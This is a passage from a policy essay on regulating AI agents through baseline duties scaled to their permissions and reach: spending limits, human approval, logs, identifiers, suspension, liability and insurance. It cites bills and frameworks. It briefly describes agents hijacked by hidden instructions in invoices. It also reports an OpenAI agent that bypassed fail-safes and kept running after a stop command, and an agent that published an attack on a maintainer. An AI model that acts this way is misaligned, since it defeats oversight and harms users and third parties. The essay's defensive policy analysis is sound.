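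Cost is part of the objection. If a safety framework, a yearly audit and incident reporting cost $500,000 a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 10% for the ten-person firm. Maldonado calls such costs a compliance tax when they fall on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A volunteer who publishes an open-source model may earn nothing from it and cannot see who uses it, so a duty to monitor users would in effect forbid publication.

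Regulators also have few people who can do this work. If the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had to cover 200 models, each of its 36 staff would have more than five, not counting any agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a wider law would take attention away from the most serious risks, while Cohere warns that compute thresholds can draw safety resources away from more immediate risks.

Rules meant for catastrophes could also become less effective if they covered widely deployed agents. In the earlier example, 500,000 copies of one agent produced 10 serious failures a day. If each failure required a report to the office that handles critical safety incidents, the office would receive 3,650 reports a year about that product alone. A report that someone had stolen a frontier model could be harder to notice among them.

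Broad rules can also discourage useful work. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on matters such as employment. By their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment merely to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They argue that such paperwork discourages people from experimenting with a new technology, and that much of its economic benefit comes from many people doing so. If dangerous models spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan would favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that restrictions on owning and using such models would work without close international cooperation, and fear that the restrictions would harm personal liberty.

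These are strong reasons not to apply a frontier law's duties to the payment agent, but weaker reasons to exempt it from regulation entirely, because most of the burden comes from duties designed for catastrophes. For instance, the estimate of 3,650 reports assumes that every failed payment would be reported to the same office as a stolen model.

Maldonado would leave everyday harms to other laws, citing rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California and changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act. None of these would require the ten-person firm to check whether its agent pays a false invoice.

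## Duties for every agent, scaled to its permissions and reach

Lawmakers could leave the frontier laws as they are and add baseline duties for everyone who builds or runs an AI agent. The duties would increase with what the agent is allowed to do and how many people it can affect. An agent that summarises reports for one office would carry almost no duties, while one that pays bills for 200,000 people would carry several, whatever model it ran on. None of the laws described so far contains such a baseline, but Singapore has published voluntary guidance that resembles one, and a US Senate bill would impose some of these duties for consumer agents.

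### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote these guidelines for organisations that deploy agents, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*. Regardless of training compute or revenue, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make particular people accountable for it, build in technical controls, and help end users act responsibly.

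The authority updated the framework on 20 May after hearing from industry. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the new version adds case studies and covers agents bought from other companies, groups of agents working together, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes.

A firm that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty under them. They could still have some effect, because a court may consider recognised guidance when judging whether a company took reasonable care, and a large customer can write the guidelines into a contract. Neither possibility puts much pressure on a small firm that sells subscriptions to customers who never negotiate terms.

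### American standards work

Agents from different companies need common technical methods for tasks such as proving to a website whom they act for. Without them, each website would have to recognise hundreds of private schemes. NIST, the American standards body, began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 and asked for comments on agents' security and identity. Its standards are voluntary. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give it more of this work.

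The NIST centre that tests AI models is in a weak position to help. Formerly CAISI, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research. Its earlier hijacking tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 were among the few independent results that small builders could use to choose a model.

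### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced his discussion draft as a bill, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It would cover agents that people use for shopping and similar activities on large online platforms (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Coverage depends on the agent's role, so an agent built on a small downloaded model would have the same duties as one built on a frontier model.

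Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes the main obligation as a "duty of loyalty" to the user. Under the June draft of its *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), an agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must also show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and it may not use the user's data for advertising or sale. No contract or consent can waive these duties. A shopping agent therefore could not choose a worse kettle because the shop pays a commission, even if the user had clicked "agree". The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would allow the purchase if the commission were disclosed and the user confirmed.

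The duties are owed only to the user. The agent that cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list was loyal to its own user, so a general baseline would also need to include duties to other people.

Loyalty is also hard to check. Goodman points out that even a cooperative provider may be unable to fully control an agent's behaviour or verify that it has stayed loyal. The draft makes some allowance for this by requiring providers to take reasonable measures and holding them responsible for a pattern of violations. In setting fines, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so penalties would rise with an agent's reach.

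The bill would not address an invoice agent that works only in a company's mailbox and bank account, or an agent that operates the user's own browser, as Perplexity's did on Amazon. It is before the Senate's commerce committee and, like the other bills, will lapse in January unless Warner reintroduces it.

### Limited permissions

A permission limit works only if it is enforced outside the model. An instruction such as "never pay more than €2,000" in the agent's prompt gives little protection, because hidden instructions in an invoice may override it. The bank or payment software has to refuse any larger payment.

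The form of the limit also matters. If the software caps each payment at €2,000, a hijacked agent can still lose €100,000 by making 50 payments in an hour. A daily cap of €10,000 would limit a day's losses to that amount. Restricting payments to suppliers already on a list would stop most attempts to send money to a stranger.

The agent's builder is best placed to provide these controls and set them narrowly at first, while the customer knows which suppliers and amounts are normal. The controls usually fail because someone widens the permissions to get a job done and never narrows them again. The law could require the builder's software to record each change and restore the narrow setting after a fixed time.

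Limits also have to apply when one agent delegates work to another. Otherwise an agent with a €2,000 spending limit could ask an agent with no limit to make a larger payment. Under Warner's draft, an agent may pass on its authority only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the recipient takes on the same duties.

### Approval of irreversible acts

The software can hold an agent's requests for irreversible actions until a person approves them. Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of an agent. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours. If only 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic found in its customers' tool calls, a person would have to review only eight a day.

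People may approve even those requests without reading them. For example, a clerk who receives 40 payment requests a day, one in 400 of them fraudulent, sees one fraud every ten working days. The clerk learns from the 399 genuine requests in between that clicking "approve" is safe.

A hijacked agent may describe a fraudulent payment as routine. To reduce this risk, the payment software, rather than the agent, should write the approval request and show clearly when a supplier's bank details have changed.

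A builder can also measure whether approval works by occasionally inserting a harmless false request. If a customer's staff approve nine out of ten of these, the approval step gives almost no protection and the customer needs a lower spending limit. These tests take time and staff may resent them, so they suit an agent that can move large sums better than one that orders stationery.

A delay can sometimes replace approval. If a bank holds payments to new suppliers for 24 hours, the customer can cancel a mistaken payment that would otherwise be permanent. However, some genuine payments will arrive late.

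### Action logs

A log records what the agent did, when it did it, which permission it used and who approved the action. Customers can use the log to find the cause of a mistake, and courts can use it as better evidence than the companies' competing accounts. The software that carries out the agent's actions should write the log, because an agent that can edit its own record can hide an error.

Logs create a privacy problem, because a full record of an email agent's activity includes the emails themselves, some from people who never chose to deal with an agent. One answer is to record the action and a hash of the document, a short code computed from its contents. If the document is found later, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent read, but nobody can reconstruct the document from the log. This also limits investigators. If an email contained hidden instructions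 and the customer has deleted it, they cannot recover those instructions from the hash.

Warner's draft requires real-time records that users can see on request and have deleted. This protects the user's privacy but could harm others. For example, the owner of the gym agent could delete the only proof that it had cancelled a stranger's reservation. A minimum retention period would prevent this. The EU AI Act already requires providers and deployers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and a baseline could set the same period for agents that spend money.

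### Identifiers and registers

Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examines identifiers, logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier is a label on an agent's requests or output that shows an AI agent is involved. It can also name the model and the company responsible. Anyone could copy a plain label, so the provider signs each request with a secret key, and the receiving website checks the signature with a matching public key. A register links the key to a company that the website or a regulator can contact.

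Under Warner's draft, providers must register with the FTC before their agents use a platform's interface for agents, and a platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered. This gives providers a reason to register even if inspectors would never find them. But it helps only with agents that need access to a large platform, and an invoice agent may never need that access.

Registration is weak evidence that an agent is safe. The draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate it. An agent could apparently operate for months before anyone checks. If 10,000 providers registered in the first year and each evaluation took two working days, the work would require about 90 full-time staff. Independent certifiers could do some of it, but they might compete for business by being lenient, even though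 the draft excludes any certifier that earns most of its revenue from a single provider or platform.

Identifiers can also let websites follow a person's activity across the internet. Chan and colleagues say all their measures raise concerns about privacy and the concentration of power. As a compromise, identifiers could work like number plates. The website would see only a number, and the register's operator would reveal the company or person behind it when a regulator or court had good reason to ask. The operator would still hold a sensitive record of who uses agents.

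### The power to suspend an agent

Withdrawing an agent's access is often the surest way to stop it. A bank can cancel the credential that lets an agent make payments even if the agent runs on a home computer that no company can reach. Under Warner's draft, users could revoke an agent's authority at any time, the FTC could remove a provider from the register, and platforms could exclude agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud. NIST would set standards for communicating revocations in real time.

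The draft also tries to stop platforms from using security as an excuse to exclude rivals. A platform that refuses an agent for failing its security standards must explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the fault, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal, but the platform may keep blocking the agent in the meantime.

Suspending a whole product can also cause harm. If a regulator switched off an office agent with 200,000 users because it was paying some invoices twice, many customers would miss payments that day. Suspending only the agent's authority to pay would prevent the double payments and let it keep reading and sorting mail.

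The suspension powers Congress is now considering are for more extreme dangers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A stop command may also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent bypassed several fail-safes and kept running until people intervened. The article gives few details and is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to withdraw an agent's credentials as well as send a stop command.

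### Incident reports and information from model makers

A reporting duty for ordinary agents would be workable only if builders reported each underlying fault once instead of reporting every failure. The widely sold agent in an earlier example had 3,650 serious failures a year, but if a dozen faults caused them all, its builder could file 12 reports. The law could require a report once a single fault has affected, say, 100 customers or cost them €100,000 in total.

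The builder can spot such a pattern only if customers complain or the agent sends back data about its errors. Even then, the builder may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits. Aviation partly solves this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system. Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, includes a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents. Firms with the most to hide will probably be the least willing to use it. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants reporting to be mandatory.

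Model makers also have to give agent builders information about their models. A useful data sheet would state how often the model followed hidden instructions in a standard test when it had access to tools, which safeguards the maker assumes the builder will add, and what changed in the latest version. The builder would report any faults it finds to the maker. The EU's existing documentation duty largely exempts the open-source models that small firms are most likely to download.

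Narrowing that exemption to require a single page of test results would cost a company like Alibaba very little, but it could burden a volunteer unless a public body supplied the test. A good result would not prove the finished agent safe, because the builder may add tools that the test did not include.

### Liability proposals

Someone must also pay when these precautions fail. Several American proposals would change who that is, most often by making developers easier to sue.

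Hashim and colleagues describe a liability in the SAFE AI Act for a model's unintended actions against third parties, but its wording is not settled. On 19 November the sponsors released an outline and said they were still seeking advice on the text. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions civil penalties for violations but not this liability. Much will depend on whether an "unintended" action includes one that an attacker caused, and whether the developer can avoid liability by showing that it took care. The bill is for frontier models, so it probably would not help someone harmed by an agent running on a small open-weight model.

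Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which addresses agents more directly, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October 2026).

Strict liability would go further than negligence, because a defendant must pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state bill that would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer that releases a model's parameters would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Businesses that build on the model or deploy it would be exempt. The bill therefore leaves ordinary harm from office agents to existing law.

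The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover far more agents. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that the bill defines AI systems broadly, treats them as products and provides several grounds for suing a developer, including strict liability, defective design and failure to warn. Liability for failure to warn would give model makers a reason to disclose known weaknesses. The bill's text (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*) covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, unlike the EU's product liability directive.

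A business that only used the product could ask the court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the business might have to stay in the case.

Hawley also has a bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that deals only with hacking. It would apply the federal hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The reported terms include no compute or revenue threshold, so a small firm that connects an open model to hacking tools could be liable. The bill would not cover other agent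 errors, such as paying the wrong supplier.

Contracts can undo some of this. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the largest agent builders now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill (2026), based on product liability, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in user agreements. Warner's bill does not settle who bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that if a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it chooses a far more expensive one than expected, the bill does not divide the cost between the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider.

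Some people doubt that agents need new liability rules. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability prevents victims from proving causation. The argument is persuasive for known failures such as prompt injection. Strict liability would help more when the failure is new, but it could make a small builder pay for a model flaw it had no means of finding.

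Liability could depend on who had control when the harm occurred. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) looks to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act for lessons. Under the Act, the company behind an authorised self-driving system is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while the system is in control. For an office agent, the builder might pay for losses from actions within the limits it recommended, while the customer might pay for losses from actions it allowed by removing those limits. Logs of permission changes would show whether the limits were in place.

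*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the American policy group ARI, recommends combining liability with safe harbours, which protect a company from some claims if it has adopted agreed safeguards, and no-fault compensation, which pays victims without deciding who was to blame. Baseline duties could supply the conditions for a safe harbour, so that a small firm that met them would know it was protected from those claims. If the duties were too weak, though, the safe harbour would leave victims worse off than under ordinary negligence law.

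### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could give a firm with few assets a reason to test its agent. The start-up in the earlier example had little reason to spend €20,000 on testing, but an insurer covering the full loss would charge at least the expected loss of €100,000 for the untested agent. If the insurer charged far less for a tested agent, the start-up would save money by testing.

The insurer has to tell the two apart, but it has little loss data for a new kind of product. So it may set every premium high, which would shut out small builders, or cover so few kinds of failure that the policy is nearly worthless.

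Flaws shared by many copies of an agent are harder to insure. If 150,000 agents each lose €1,000 on the same day once every 41 years, the average cost is about €24 per agent per year, or €3.7 million in total. But an insurer that had collected this amount for five years would have about €18 million to meet claims of €150 million. It could buy cover from larger insurers, cap its payments or require spending limits that keep such a loss small. Spending limits would also protect people who never make a claim.

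### An illustration with three levels

The following sketch assigns duties according to the most powerful action an agent can take without asking. It is not an existing proposal, and its numbers are only examples.

| Duty | Only reads | Spends within a limit | Changes critical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Summarises a firm's reports | Pays invoices | Updates live hospital software |
| Permissions | Named folders, with no way to send data out | €2,000 a payment and €10,000 a day | Access for one task, which then expires |
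| Human approval | None | New suppliers and changed bank details | Every irreversible change, by someone who did not start the task |
| Log | None | Actions and approvals, for six months | The same, for two years |
| Identification | None | Names its customer when it contacts anyone | Signed identifier and entry in a register |
| Suspension | Customer can switch it off | Customer or bank can withdraw access to money | The same for every system, with a rehearsed return to manual work |
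| Incident reports | None | Faults affecting 100 customers or costing €100,000 | Every serious failure, within 72 hours |
| Test before release | Builder checks that it cannot send data out | Builder tests it with hidden instructions | Outside tester does so |
| Insurance | None | Enough to cover one day's limit for affected customers | Set for each sector |

The permissions in the first column are narrower than "only reads" suggests. An agent that can read confidential files and open web pages can leak a file by putting its text in the address of a page it opens, so software should treat opening an outside page as sending data.

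Duties would also depend on reach. A builder with more than 100,000 users at any permission level might have to register and publish its test results, while a trial with fewer than 100 users might need no incident reports. The ten-person firm's payment agent would belong in the middle column, and the firm would take on the extra duties because the agent has 200,000 users. If a customer connected the agent to live hospital software, the customer would take on the duties in the last column, because the builder might not know about the change. The builder would have to supply the controls the customer needed to meet those duties.

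"Critical" would need a narrow definition, such as a system whose failure could injure people or cut off a service for thousands. A bookkeeping database may be critical to its owner, but including every such database would put most useful office agents in the strictest category.

The burden on small firms depends heavily on their size. If testing costs the ten-person firm $30,000 a year, logs cost 10 cents per user and insurance costs $40,000, the firm would pay $90,000, or 1.8% of its $5 million revenue, compared with 10% under full frontier duties in the earlier example. But for a firm with $200,000 in revenue, testing alone would cost 15% of revenue. A free public test suite and safe settings built into common scaffolds would help such a firm more than an exemption that left its customers unprotected.

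### How frontier duties fit on top

A frontier developer would keep its existing duties for the model, and whoever built or ran an agent would have the baseline duties for it. OpenAI would still assess its model for catastrophic risks, while HubSpot would limit what its Breeze agents could do with a customer's records. Anthropic would have both sets of duties for Claude Code because it makes the model and the agent. A builder could reuse the model developer's test results and check only what its own tools added.

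A model on isolated computers without tools would fall under the frontier duties but not the baseline duties. The baseline duties would apply as soon as its developer let it act on outside systems, even in a test. They would therefore have to cover running an agent as well as selling one, or they would miss attacks by agents still under test, such as the one on Hugging Face.

Separate reporting channels would keep reports of ordinary payment faults away from the office that handles stolen frontier models. In the United States, a state could probably set baseline duties for agents even if Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, because that version leaves states free to regulate how businesses deploy AI.

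### Agents that no register reaches

Someone who combines a downloaded model with a free scaffold can ignore every duty in the table. Warner's draft counts this person as a provider, who must register before the agent uses a platform's interface, but an agent that works through a browser can avoid that interface. Inspecting home computers would be impractical and would seriously invade privacy.

The services these agents use can apply the remaining controls. A bank can limit payments and an email company can limit the number of messages, whatever software sends them. These limits also work when the agent's owner is dishonest. However, they put much of the burden on banks and platforms, and a cautious bank or platform may block independent agents along with harmful ones.

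Some agents hardly need those services. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer maintainer in a blog post, needed only somewhere to publish. Defamation or harassment law may apply to its operator, but the victim has to find that person first. Making operators easy to find would require web hosts to verify the identity of everyone who publishes, including people who have never used an agent.
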